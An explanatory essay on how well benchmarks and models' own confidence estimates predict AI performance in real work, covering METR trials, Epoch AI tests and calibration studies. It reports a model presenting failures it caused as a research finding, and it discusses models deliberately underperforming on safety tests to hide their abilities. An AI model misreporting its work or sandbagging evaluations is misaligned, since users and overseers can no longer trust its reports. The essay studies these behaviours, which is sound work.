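Anthropic relied on its employees' experience because it could no longer learn enough from test scores about how a model would do in an actual job. Grades with good predictive validity would be more useful, because models with higher grades would also produce better results outside the test.

A benchmark can rank models correctly even if its scores don't match their success rates in real work. Suppose three models score 50%, 70% and 90% on a benchmark and then complete 20%, 30% and 40% of a company's own tasks. The scores are much higher than the completion rates but correlate perfectly with them, so the company could use the benchmark to choose a model but not to decide how many engineers to hire. If the same models instead completed 80%, 70% and 60% of the tasks, the average score would match the average completion rate, but the ranking would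 be reversed, and a company that bought the top scorer would get the weakest model.

Maintainers accepted only about 40% of AI patches that had passed the tests, which is evidence about the level of AI performance in real work. METR's trials with working developers also provide evidence about that level, but they measure the time people save.

### A trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised METR trial with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The AI tools it tested are long out of date, but its design is still useful. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

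1. A developer chose a real issue in the project and split it up if it would take more than two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. Those who could were free to choose any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
4. The developer did the work, made any changes that a reviewer asked for, and reported the total time.

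The effect of AI is the percentage change in average time:

$$S=\frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}}-1.$$

Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts to predict the result. The table's last column applies each figure to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Change in time | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | −39% | 61 minutes |
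| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

The developers defined their tasks before the coin flip, so AI could not improve the result simply by producing more code. Earlier field studies found that AI raised output by 14% to 51%, but they measured output in lines of code, saved changes or pull requests, which can all rise if code becomes wordier or someone splits one change into several.

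The slowdown had a wide confidence interval, from 2% to 39%, and was measured among developers who knew their projects unusually well. In METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers, people with that knowledge worked much faster than newcomers, so a tool that saves a newcomer hours may save an expert very little. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, against six, and no clear answer on the rest.

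The gap between how developers thought AI affected their speed and its measured effect may matter for longer than the slowdown itself. After weeks of using the tools, the developers had barely changed their minds and still believed AI had saved them time, although it had slowed them down.

### Why the follow-up gave no clear answer

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

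METR considers both figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

If developers hold back a few tasks from a trial, the results can miss most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 4% of the time on seven of them and 50% on the other three. The average saving is about 18%. If the developer submits only the seven, the measured saving will be 4%.

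Developers' hours were also hard to record because they often worked on something else while an agent was running. Some left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others told METR that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, so saving time did not always mean they had done the same work faster.

METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, and that its raw results probably understate the benefit. It considers the data very weak evidence for how much the benefit grew. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to account for the missing tasks and developers and estimated a 20% speedup. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour a high figure and doesn't offer the result as a best guess. Any such correction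 depends on a guess about what the missing tasks were like, and the people who withheld those tasks expected AI to help most with them.

A trial could instead assign each developer to work either with or without AI throughout. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. METR is also considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which it chooses the tasks. Finding people willing to work without AI will get harder as the tools improve.

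### The fourfold estimate at Anthropic

Asking people how much AI helps them is much easier than measuring the effect on their work. Anthropic asked its own staff and reported that Claude Mythos Preview had made them about four times as productive. But it estimated that even doubling the overall pace of research this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that nobody outside Anthropic knows what the employees were estimating. Redwood, an AI safety research group, distinguishes several meanings of such a figure:

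- how much longer the company's work last week would have taken without AI
- how much faster every employee would have to work, without AI, for the company to do equally well
- how many times more employees the company would need, without AI, to do equally well
- what share of the work AI does, for example the share of lines of code

These measures can differ greatly. Suppose an engineer uses AI to build a small charting tool in one hour instead of four. By the first measure, the engineer worked four times as fast. But if the tool was worth only an hour and a half of work, the engineer would never have built it without AI, and the company has gained half an hour rather than three hours.

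Redwood prefers the measure in the second item and puts it at about 1.55 for Anthropic, with low confidence. It then converts this kind of speedup into research progress. Let L be how many times faster the employees work, with the computing power for experiments held constant. Redwood assumes that two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from larger training runs, which faster employees don't affect:

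$$\text{overall progress}=\tfrac{2}{3}L^{0.55}+\tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The exponent is below 1 because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. A true fourfold speedup would make progress about 1.75 times as fast, while the 1.55-fold speedup that Redwood itself estimates would make it about 1.2 times as fast. Doubling the rate of progress would take a speedup of about 5.3 times, far less than the roughly fortyfold gain that Anthropic's statement implies.

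The formula's result depends heavily on the exponent, which is a guess. Redwood considers values of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With L = 4, these give 1.3 and 2.1, so Anthropic's figure, taken literally, could put the company either well below a doubling or slightly above it. Redwood is right that the fourfold figure means little without the survey question, but its own estimate of 1.55 is also an opinion from people outside the company.

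METR's later investigation at Anthropic doesn't settle the matter either. Its central estimates imply that progress was about 1.7 times as fast by October 2026 because of AI. Under Redwood's formula, that corresponds to a speedup of about 3.8, but METR's estimates range from about 1.7 to 9. The investigation also covered a period when Anthropic had newer models than Mythos Preview.

METR (2026) published a survey in May that asked people separately how much AI increased their speed and how much it increased the value of what they produced. METR called surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence, and said their most severe problem is that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. In the 2025 trial, developers thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, when the true figure was about 0.84, so they overestimated their speed by roughly half. The same error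 would reduce a fourfold gain to about 2.7, although Anthropic's employees may have been more or less accurate.

### Real tasks at Epoch AI

In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Epoch AI avoided the problem of estimating time by testing whether a model's work was good enough to use. One of its researchers tried to hand three of his own tasks to AI in February 2026, when GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts on the GDPval benchmark of professional tasks. Claude Code built a working web interface for an economic model, but many of its predictions differed widely from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that was still full of small errors after about forty comments. A third agent copied an article to a newsletter site but made up the footnotes. The researcher spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each task, so a more patient user might have got better results.

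Epoch AI then built a larger test from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised everything those two models produced.

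The criteria a model misses can matter more than the ones it meets. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An employee who relied on that report would have drawn a false conclusion.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a November test that included newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Graders who marked the work by hand gave Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work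 by people, so a company that let a model choose between the two would often keep the worse version.

A model can average 82% without finishing any tasks because a task counts as finished only if nothing important is wrong. If a task had ten criteria and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten only about 14% of the time. With a 65% chance, that would fall to about 1%. Real criteria aren't independent, but the example suggests that the share of usable work could rise quickly once the average gets close to 100%.

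Epoch AI's choice of tasks also made complete failure more likely. Hong and colleagues say they removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The remaining tasks are therefore ones that models had not yet mastered. They also come from a single research organisation, and the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that called for judgement. Models would probably do better at fixing software than these results suggest.

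### Whether the order of the models holds up

Grades seem to rank models well when the models are far apart in ability. The Remote Labor Index tests models on real freelance projects, and people judge whether each model's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models completed substantially more of these projects than their predecessors. The newest models also tend to score higher on benchmarks. But this agreement is weak evidence for any particular benchmark, because almost any measure that improves over time would rank new models above old ones.

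A benchmark can also rank models correctly but exaggerate how fast they improve. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that this is happening with time horizons. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that models inside OpenAI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. Forecasts based on such an extrapolation would be further off each month, even though the chart might still work for picking the better of two models.

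The leading models, which buyers most want to compare, are much harder to rank. In October, the results from Epoch AI's index and its real tasks agreed. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* listed GPT-6 Astra at 166 points on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, and the two tied on the real tasks. Their successors also scored about the same on the index in November, but they were 17 points apart on the real tasks.

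Other comparisons of those successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, also conflict. In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives their standing on two general indices, one of them from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested them on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, chip design and software engineering. OpenAI published its own comparison on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional assignments.

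| Measure | Which model did better | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | Neither | Zvi |
| Artificial Analysis index | Fable 5.2, by three points | Zvi |
| GDPx | GPT-6.2 Astra | Kan and colleagues |
| Agents' Last Exam | GPT-6.2 Astra, by 5.5 points | IBTimes UK |
| Epoch AI's real tasks | Fable 5.2, by 17 points | Hong |

Some of the disagreement comes from how the models were run. According to thezvi, Fable 5.2 loses its lead on the Artificial Analysis index when run at its second-highest reasoning setting instead of its highest. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra's score covers all 122 tasks but Fable 5.2's covers only 113, because the leaderboard left out nine tasks in which another model had taken over.

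The mix of subjects in a grade matters too. Although GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on GDPx, Kan and colleagues call it bad at software engineering. Lee similarly found that, in the previous generation, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on an index of only software engineering benchmarks. Someone buying a model to write code should therefore look at the software engineering grade, even though it rests on fewer benchmarks.

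Users' preferences favour neither index. thezvi collected reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra and found most of them negative, despite its high scores. Users complained that it solves very hard problems but misjudges what they want. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make its new models pleasant to use. People who post their reactions online aren't a random sample of users, and they may prefer a model for its manner rather than its results. Still, their complaint fits the low marks Epoch AI's graders gave the model.

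Comparing two models can't show how well a benchmark ranks models in general, and even Epoch AI's six are very few. With six models, the rank correlation between benchmark scores and real results would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a benchmark could predict real results fairly well and still fall short of that threshold.

Records of real software projects could supply far more data. METR noted in February 2026 that Claude Code had written about 4% of the changes saved on GitHub. Researchers could check how many such changes maintainers merged, and how many later caused defects or needed rewriting. But developers decide which model gets which task. If they give the hardest work to the model with the highest score, its changes may fail more often than a weaker model's, which would make the benchmark seem less predictive than it is. A fair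 comparison would assign incoming requests to models at random, hide the model's name from reviewers and follow the code for months. Most of the models would be out of date by then, though the benchmark might still be in use.

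## Asking a model in advance whether it will succeed

Even a grade that predicted real results well would be an average over many tasks. Someone with a particular task could instead ask the model how likely it is to succeed. Researchers use three steps to test how reliable such answers are.

1. They show the model a task and ask how likely it is to succeed, without letting it start work.
2. They give the model the same task separately and grade the result.
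3. They compare the estimates with the results over many tasks.

*Blind Spots* (2026), which tests models on command-line tasks, asks for five estimates per task and averages them, because a model can give a different number each time. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that models were significantly less overconfident on exam-style questions when separate prompts asked for their confidence and their answer.

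### How to score the estimates

Let $p_i$ be the model's estimate for task i, and let $y_i$ be 1 if it solves the task and 0 if it fails. Overconfidence is the average estimate minus the actual success rate:

$$\text{overconfidence}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i.$$

Calibration is a stricter standard than having no overconfidence on average. A calibrated model solves about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success, about 20% of those to which it gives 20%, and so on. A model that solved half its tasks, but gave 10% to each one it solved and 90% to each one it failed, would be very poorly calibrated. It would still have no overconfidence on average, because its mean prediction of 50% would match its success rate.

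The Brier score is the average squared error of the estimates, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

Answering 50% every time gives a Brier score of 0.25, whatever happens.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen solved task got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

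A model can be well calibrated and still be no help in choosing tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares two agents that review code. One gives every submission a 70% chance of being correct, while the other gives correct submissions 95% and incorrect ones 30%. If 70% of the submissions are correct, the first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its Brier score is 0.21. The second has an AUROC of 1 and a Brier score of about 0.03.

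### Ten tasks, before and after a correction

Suppose a model estimates its chance of solving each of ten tasks, then attempts them and solves five. Its estimates were 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 for the tasks it solved, and 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 for the tasks it failed. The average estimate is 0.78 and the success rate is 0.50, so its overconfidence is 0.28.

The AUROC comes from comparing each solved task with each failed one, which makes 25 pairs. Each solved task at 0.9 ties with one failed task and beats four, for 4.5 points. Each solved task at 0.8 gets 3.5 points, and the one at 0.7 gets 2. The total is 18 points out of 25, or 0.72.

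Now subtract 0.28 from every estimate.

| Measure | Original estimates | Lowered by 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Overconfidence | 0.28 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.298 | 0.220 |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The correction removes the overconfidence and improves the Brier score, but the estimates are no better at separating the tasks the model will solve from those it won't. As *Last Step Matters* (2026) notes, any adjustment that keeps the estimates in the same order leaves the AUROC unchanged. Anyone with a record of a model's past results can make such a correction, but improving the AUROC requires new information about the tasks or the model.

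Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, give a real example of a model with the right average but poor discrimination. They trained a small model to decide whether to solve a maths problem itself or pass it to a stronger system. It chose to solve 82.4% of the problems and could solve 81.8%. But 21% of its decisions were wrong, compared with about 18% if it had attempted every problem.

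### Where the question came from

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) distinguished between a model judging whether an answer it has written is correct, which they called P(True), and judging whether it knows the answer to a question before proposing one, which they called P(IK), for "I know". P(IK) is the forerunner of in-advance confidence.

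To get P(IK), the researchers added a small component to the model that outputs a probability, rather than relying on the model's own words. They trained the component and the model together. The target for each training question was the share of the model's 30 answers that were correct. The largest model had 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

After training on trivia questions, this model had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.687 on short Python programming problems. When the training also included Python problems, its AUROC on them rose to 0.881. Its estimates for unfamiliar kinds of task were often poorly calibrated, and mostly too low.

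P(IK) also changed sensibly when the model was given new information. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, and rose to 78% when the researchers put an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

An estimate like this could reflect what the model knows or just how hard the question is for anyone. To distinguish these, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different data, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model's average estimate was about six percentage points higher on the questions that only it got right. This suggests that the estimates partly reflected what the particular model knew, but not by much.

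Later researchers usually ask the model for a probability in words, as a user would, without special training. They test models that companies have trained further to act as assistants, which Kadavath and colleagues expected to be less well calibrated than the models they studied. They have also moved from short questions to programming work and decisions in which a wrong estimate has bad consequences.

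### Estimates for 1,140 Python tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) made two of these changes together. Their first experiment used the 1,140 tasks of BigCodeBench, in which a model writes a Python function from a description. They told the model not to solve the problem, warned it that a wrong prediction could lead to a very costly mistake, and asked it to reply only with the percentage chance that it would solve the problem correctly in one attempt.

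The tested models came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still had an AUROC above 0.5, so their estimates were better than chance at separating the tasks they would solve from the ones they would not.

More capable models did not generally give better estimates. The researchers ordered each family by its average score on four benchmarks, including BigCodeBench itself, and found no trend among the Llama or GPT models. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with each step up in capability, and discrimination also seemed to improve. But most Claude models still had lower AUROCs than several Llama and GPT models, so part of their improvement was catching up with the other families.

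### Why the models could not reason first

Many recent models write out hidden reasoning before they reply. BigCodeBench tasks are short enough that a model could solve one in this reasoning, then base its estimate on the finished solution. To prevent this, Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning budget to zero.

Turning reasoning off prevents a model from solving the task before it predicts whether it will succeed. But most users leave reasoning on, so the result is less useful for predicting how their own tools will behave. Users also have little need for a prediction if a task takes seconds, because the model can simply try it. Predictions matter more for long tasks, which a model can't complete while reasoning about its prediction. Researchers can therefore leave reasoning on for these tasks, as Barkan and colleagues did with some models in a third experiment.

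A prompt can also forbid the model to work on the problem. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026) does this for maths problems by telling the model that starting to solve the problem counts as failing the task. It also limits the reply to 256 tokens, which leaves little room to work on the problem anyway.

### Nine contracts at a dollar each

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether models could use their estimates to make money. A model played a software contractor that received nine offers in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task. For each offer, it estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. An accepted contract paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. With each new offer, the model could see all its earlier decisions and results.

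The researchers made exactly half of the offers solvable. They found 271 tasks that all the models solved and 193 that all of them failed. A sequence of nine offers, each solvable or not, has 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns, and they ran each pattern once with randomly drawn tasks. Two models released later, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, got slightly different tasks to keep the same balance.

Let h be the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts, and f the share of unsolvable ones. Its expected profit per offer, in dollars, is

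$$\tfrac{1}{2}h-\tfrac{1}{2}f.$$

A model that accepts every offer has h = f = 1 and earns nothing on average, because its gains and losses cancel. A model that declines every offer also earns nothing. A model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per offer.

A model can profit without getting better at telling which tasks it will complete and which it will fail. Suppose the ten tasks from the earlier example are contracts on the same terms, and the model accepts those where its estimated chance of success reaches some minimum.

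| Lowest estimate it accepts | Solved | Failed | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 | 5 | $0 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 4 | $1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2 | $2 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1 | $1 |

The estimates are the same in every row, and so is the AUROC of 0.72. Being more selective helps the model because its estimates already separated good contracts from bad ones to some extent. Declining contracts at random would not help, because it would remove good and bad ones equally.

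At a minimum of 0.8, the model also succeeds on 67% of the tasks it attempts, up from 50%. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses a similar measure, an agent's success rate when it attempts only the half of its tasks where its early confidence is highest.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted most contracts at first but only about half by the fifth offer, which raised its profit even though its AUROC didn't improve. GPT-4.1's AUROC improved slightly, but the model kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and earned roughly nothing. Profits also rose a great deal for the other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, again mainly because they declined more contracts. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, so greater general capability didn't guarantee better decisions.

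Every model was still overconfident after nine offers, with an average estimate above 50%, even though they had been told in the instructions that failing an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence.

The design limits what the results can show about self-knowledge, because the main set contained only tasks that all the models solved or all of them failed. A model could therefore do well just by recognising which tasks are hard for language models in general, without knowing anything about its own particular strengths.

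### Rational decisions from wrong estimates

If a contractor cares only about average profit, it should accept a contract when the expected gain is positive. With a chance of success p, the expected gain is

$$p\times 1-(1-p)\times 1=2p-1,$$

so it should accept whenever p is above 0.5. All ten estimates in the example are above 0.5. A model that believed them would accept every contract and expect to earn $5.60, but would actually earn nothing. Its decisions would be rational given its estimates, and the estimates would be wrong. If it first lowered every estimate by 0.28, the same rule would select the six best contracts and earn $2. Correcting overconfidence can therefore improve decisions even though it adds nothing to discrimination.

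Barkan and colleagues checked whether the models' decisions fitted their stated estimates. They looked for a cut-off estimate above which a model accepted contracts and below which it declined them, and let the cut-off change with the money the model had made so far. These cut-offs matched nearly all the decisions.

The cut-offs also show how heavily a model weighs losses. Let u(w) be the value it places on a total profit of w dollars. At the cut-off $p_T$, accepting and declining are equally good:

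$$p_T\,u(w+1)+(1-p_T)\,u(w-1)=u(w).$$

If u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, the equation with a cut-off of 0.8 gives u(−1) = −4, so losing a dollar counts four times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk averse in this sense. This made up for some of their overconfidence, since a model that accepts only when it estimates at least an 80% chance of success can overestimate its chances somewhat and still profit on average.

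Calling this behaviour "rational" is a fairly weak claim, because the researchers fitted the cut-offs to the decisions afterwards. The models also wrote the estimate and the decision in the same short reply, which makes it easy for the two to agree. They may have seemed risk-averse partly because the researchers told them to decline any contract they weren't confident about. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated estimate may differ from whatever guides its decisions, though they take the close fit as evidence that the two are related.

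*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* tests whether models use their own confidence well when they act, rather than asking them to state estimates. It found increasingly strong evidence of this ability in leading models released since early 2024. Its questions were about facts and reasoning rather than programming, which may be why its trend is clearer than the mixed one Barkan and colleagues found.

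Overconfidence could also make it harder for a model to hide its abilities in a safety test. To reach a particular low score, a model has to predict which tasks it could solve. Suppose it expects to solve 78 of 100 tasks and deliberately fails half of those, aiming for a score of 39. If it can solve only 50, and it deliberately fails half of them, it will score 25. Barkan and colleagues think developers could probably detect such a large undershoot in the models the study tested.

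### Newer models and harder tasks

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of these two experiments on the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on realistic programming work. It tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Before a model started a task, an agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The agent could read the project's files and history but could not change or run anything.

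| Model | Tasks solved | AUROC of advance estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.53 |

The estimates sometimes included useful reasoning. For a task about a browser's dark mode, one agent gave a 45% chance of success because the solution needed an exact setting name that it couldn't look up, and its patch failed. But with only 100 tasks, the 95% confidence intervals for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 both extend down to about 0.5, so neither model clearly did better than guessing.

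Gemini 3 Pro's estimates of its chance of success averaged 99%, which left almost no room to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. Its actual success rate was 22%, and faulty tests can't explain much of the gap. Datacurve's audit suggested that SWE-Bench Pro understates success by about 15 points, and correcting for that would still leave a gap of more than 60 points.

Asking several models doesn't necessarily help either. On 87% of the tasks, the three models agreed about whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

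A model can also overestimate its chances on open research problems while still having some ability to rank them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model gave an average probability of 62% for solving 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. It solved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time, but its AUROC was 0.71. It solved six of the 26 conjectures it had rated at 70% or higher, and three of the other 61. A mathematician could use that ranking to allocate computing time while ignoring the percentages.

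All of its estimates were 50% or higher. If the set contained only conjectures the model already considered promising, it could be less overconfident on a random selection.

Yang and colleagues also tested untrained models from several families, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, on 490 maths problems. Before answering, each model chose to solve the problem or pass it on. Every model chose to solve more problems than it got right. This is consistent with overconfidence but doesn't prove it. A perfectly calibrated model that gave each problem a 70% chance might reasonably attempt them all and would still fail 30% of them. The dollar contracts are a clearer test because they state what a failure costs.

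More recent models still overestimate themselves when they forecast from a record of their own work. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, these forecasts were 13 to 40 points too high, and Gemini 4 Argon overestimated the most.

### "What level of engineer are you?"

A user might prefer to ask a model once for a general rating rather than for an estimate on every task. No published study seems to have asked models for their professional level and checked the answers. To establish a model's correct level, researchers would need tasks that many engineers at known levels had also attempted, and current coding benchmarks don't have such a set. Every's comparison, for instance, included only two senior engineers.

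Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, gave ten models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure people's general belief in their own abilities. It has ten statements, such as "I can solve most problems if I invest the necessary effort". A model rates each from 1 to 4, so totals run from 10 to 40. The models answered it on its own and again after maths, social-reasoning and summarising tasks.

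The models' answers were consistent, with 95% of individual ratings identical across three repetitions, but they didn't reflect ability. All ten models answered the maths questions perfectly, yet their total self-ratings afterwards ranged from 18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 31 for Grok 4. One mid-sized Qwen model gave itself the minimum of 10 when it had done no task, and 30 after the maths. Grok 4 also gave itself 31 after summarising, although its summaries left out important details.

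This study is weak evidence about engineers' levels because it had only three questions per subject and none about programming. Some of its statements, such as one about staying calm, also hardly apply to a model. It does show that a model can give the same inaccurate answer every time.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found a similar weakness in newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. In one test, models predicted how well they would do on different subjects. The correlation between their predictions and their results was 0.06 when they saw only a general description, and 0.43 when they saw the exact questions. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the model itself gave almost the same correlation, 0.40.

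The models tested mostly found the same subjects hard, so this test could detect little self-knowledge. Still, the difference between 0.06 and 0.43 is a good reason to show a model the actual task instead of asking how good it is at that kind of work.

A predicted benchmark score is a general rating that is easier to check. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) had GPT-5 predict published results, not specifically its own, from written descriptions of each test and how researchers had run it. Its predictions were off by 14.6 points on average, or 9.9 when it was most confident. Predictions with errors that large could not reliably rank the leading models on many coding benchmarks. On FrontierCode 1.1, for example, the best and worst of eight models scored fewer than 11 points apart.

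## How models judge work in progress and finished work

A model that has read the code and edited the right file knows more about a task than one that has only seen the description, so its estimates of success should get better as it works. Probability theory makes this precise. Let y be 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $p_t$ be the estimate of an ideal forecaster who uses everything known at time t and forgets nothing. Then, at any later time u,

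$$E[p_u]=E[p_t]=E[y],\qquad E[(p_u-y)^2]\le E[(p_t-y)^2].$$

The first part means the average estimate over many tasks should stay the same, because increases on tasks that are going well cancel decreases on the others. The second means the expected Brier score never gets worse. Suppose a model will solve five of ten tasks. Its estimates could start at 50% on all ten and finish at 90% on those it solves and 10% on those it fails. The average estimate stays at 50% while the Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.01.

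### An estimate after every tool call

Barkan and colleagues tested this expectation in their third experiment, on 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (a technical problem ruled out the other one). Each model could make up to 70 tool calls per task, which was rarely too few. After every call, they asked the model for the probability that it would eventually succeed. After it submitted its answer, they asked it to reflect on the answer and give a final estimate. They tested five OpenAI and five Claude models, counting different reasoning settings separately.

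Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Faulty tests can't explain why overconfidence rose during the work, because estimates from every step are compared with the same final verdicts.

Discrimination improved significantly from the first estimate to the last for only four of the ten: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps and then fell below where it had started. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which separated those tasks from the rest, but their confidence on tasks they would fail slowly rose to a similar level.

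Several Sonnet models then improved significantly when they reflected on the submitted answer. Looking back at the finished work apparently gave them information missing from their running estimates. The researchers were surprised that reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

### A second agent running the same model

In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, a separate agent running the same model gave estimates before, during and after the work. During the work, it saw the record of the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps, and afterwards it saw the finished patch. It still couldn't run anything, so it had to judge the code by reading it. In another version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

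The table shows the average estimate on the 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, with the AUROC in brackets.

| When the second agent judged | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| After 50% | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| After 75% | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
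| Finished patch | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Finished patch, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

The second agent's confidence estimates fell as it saw more of the work, then rose again when it saw a complete patch. Kaddour and colleagues call the drop "cold feet". It brought the average estimates closer to the actual success rates, and Claude's average even ended up ten points too low. But confidence fell about as much on attempts that would succeed as on those that would fail, so stopping the low-confidence attempts would have discarded many good ones. Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose to 0.64, though it solved only 22 tasks.

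All three models were slightly worse at telling successes from failures after seeing the patch than before the work began. None of these differences is statistically significant, but the lack of any improvement is surprising. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from what makes the task hard. For the browser's dark-mode task, the advance estimate was a 45% chance of success. The agent that reviewed the failed patch judged that its logic seemed sound and put the chance at 82%.

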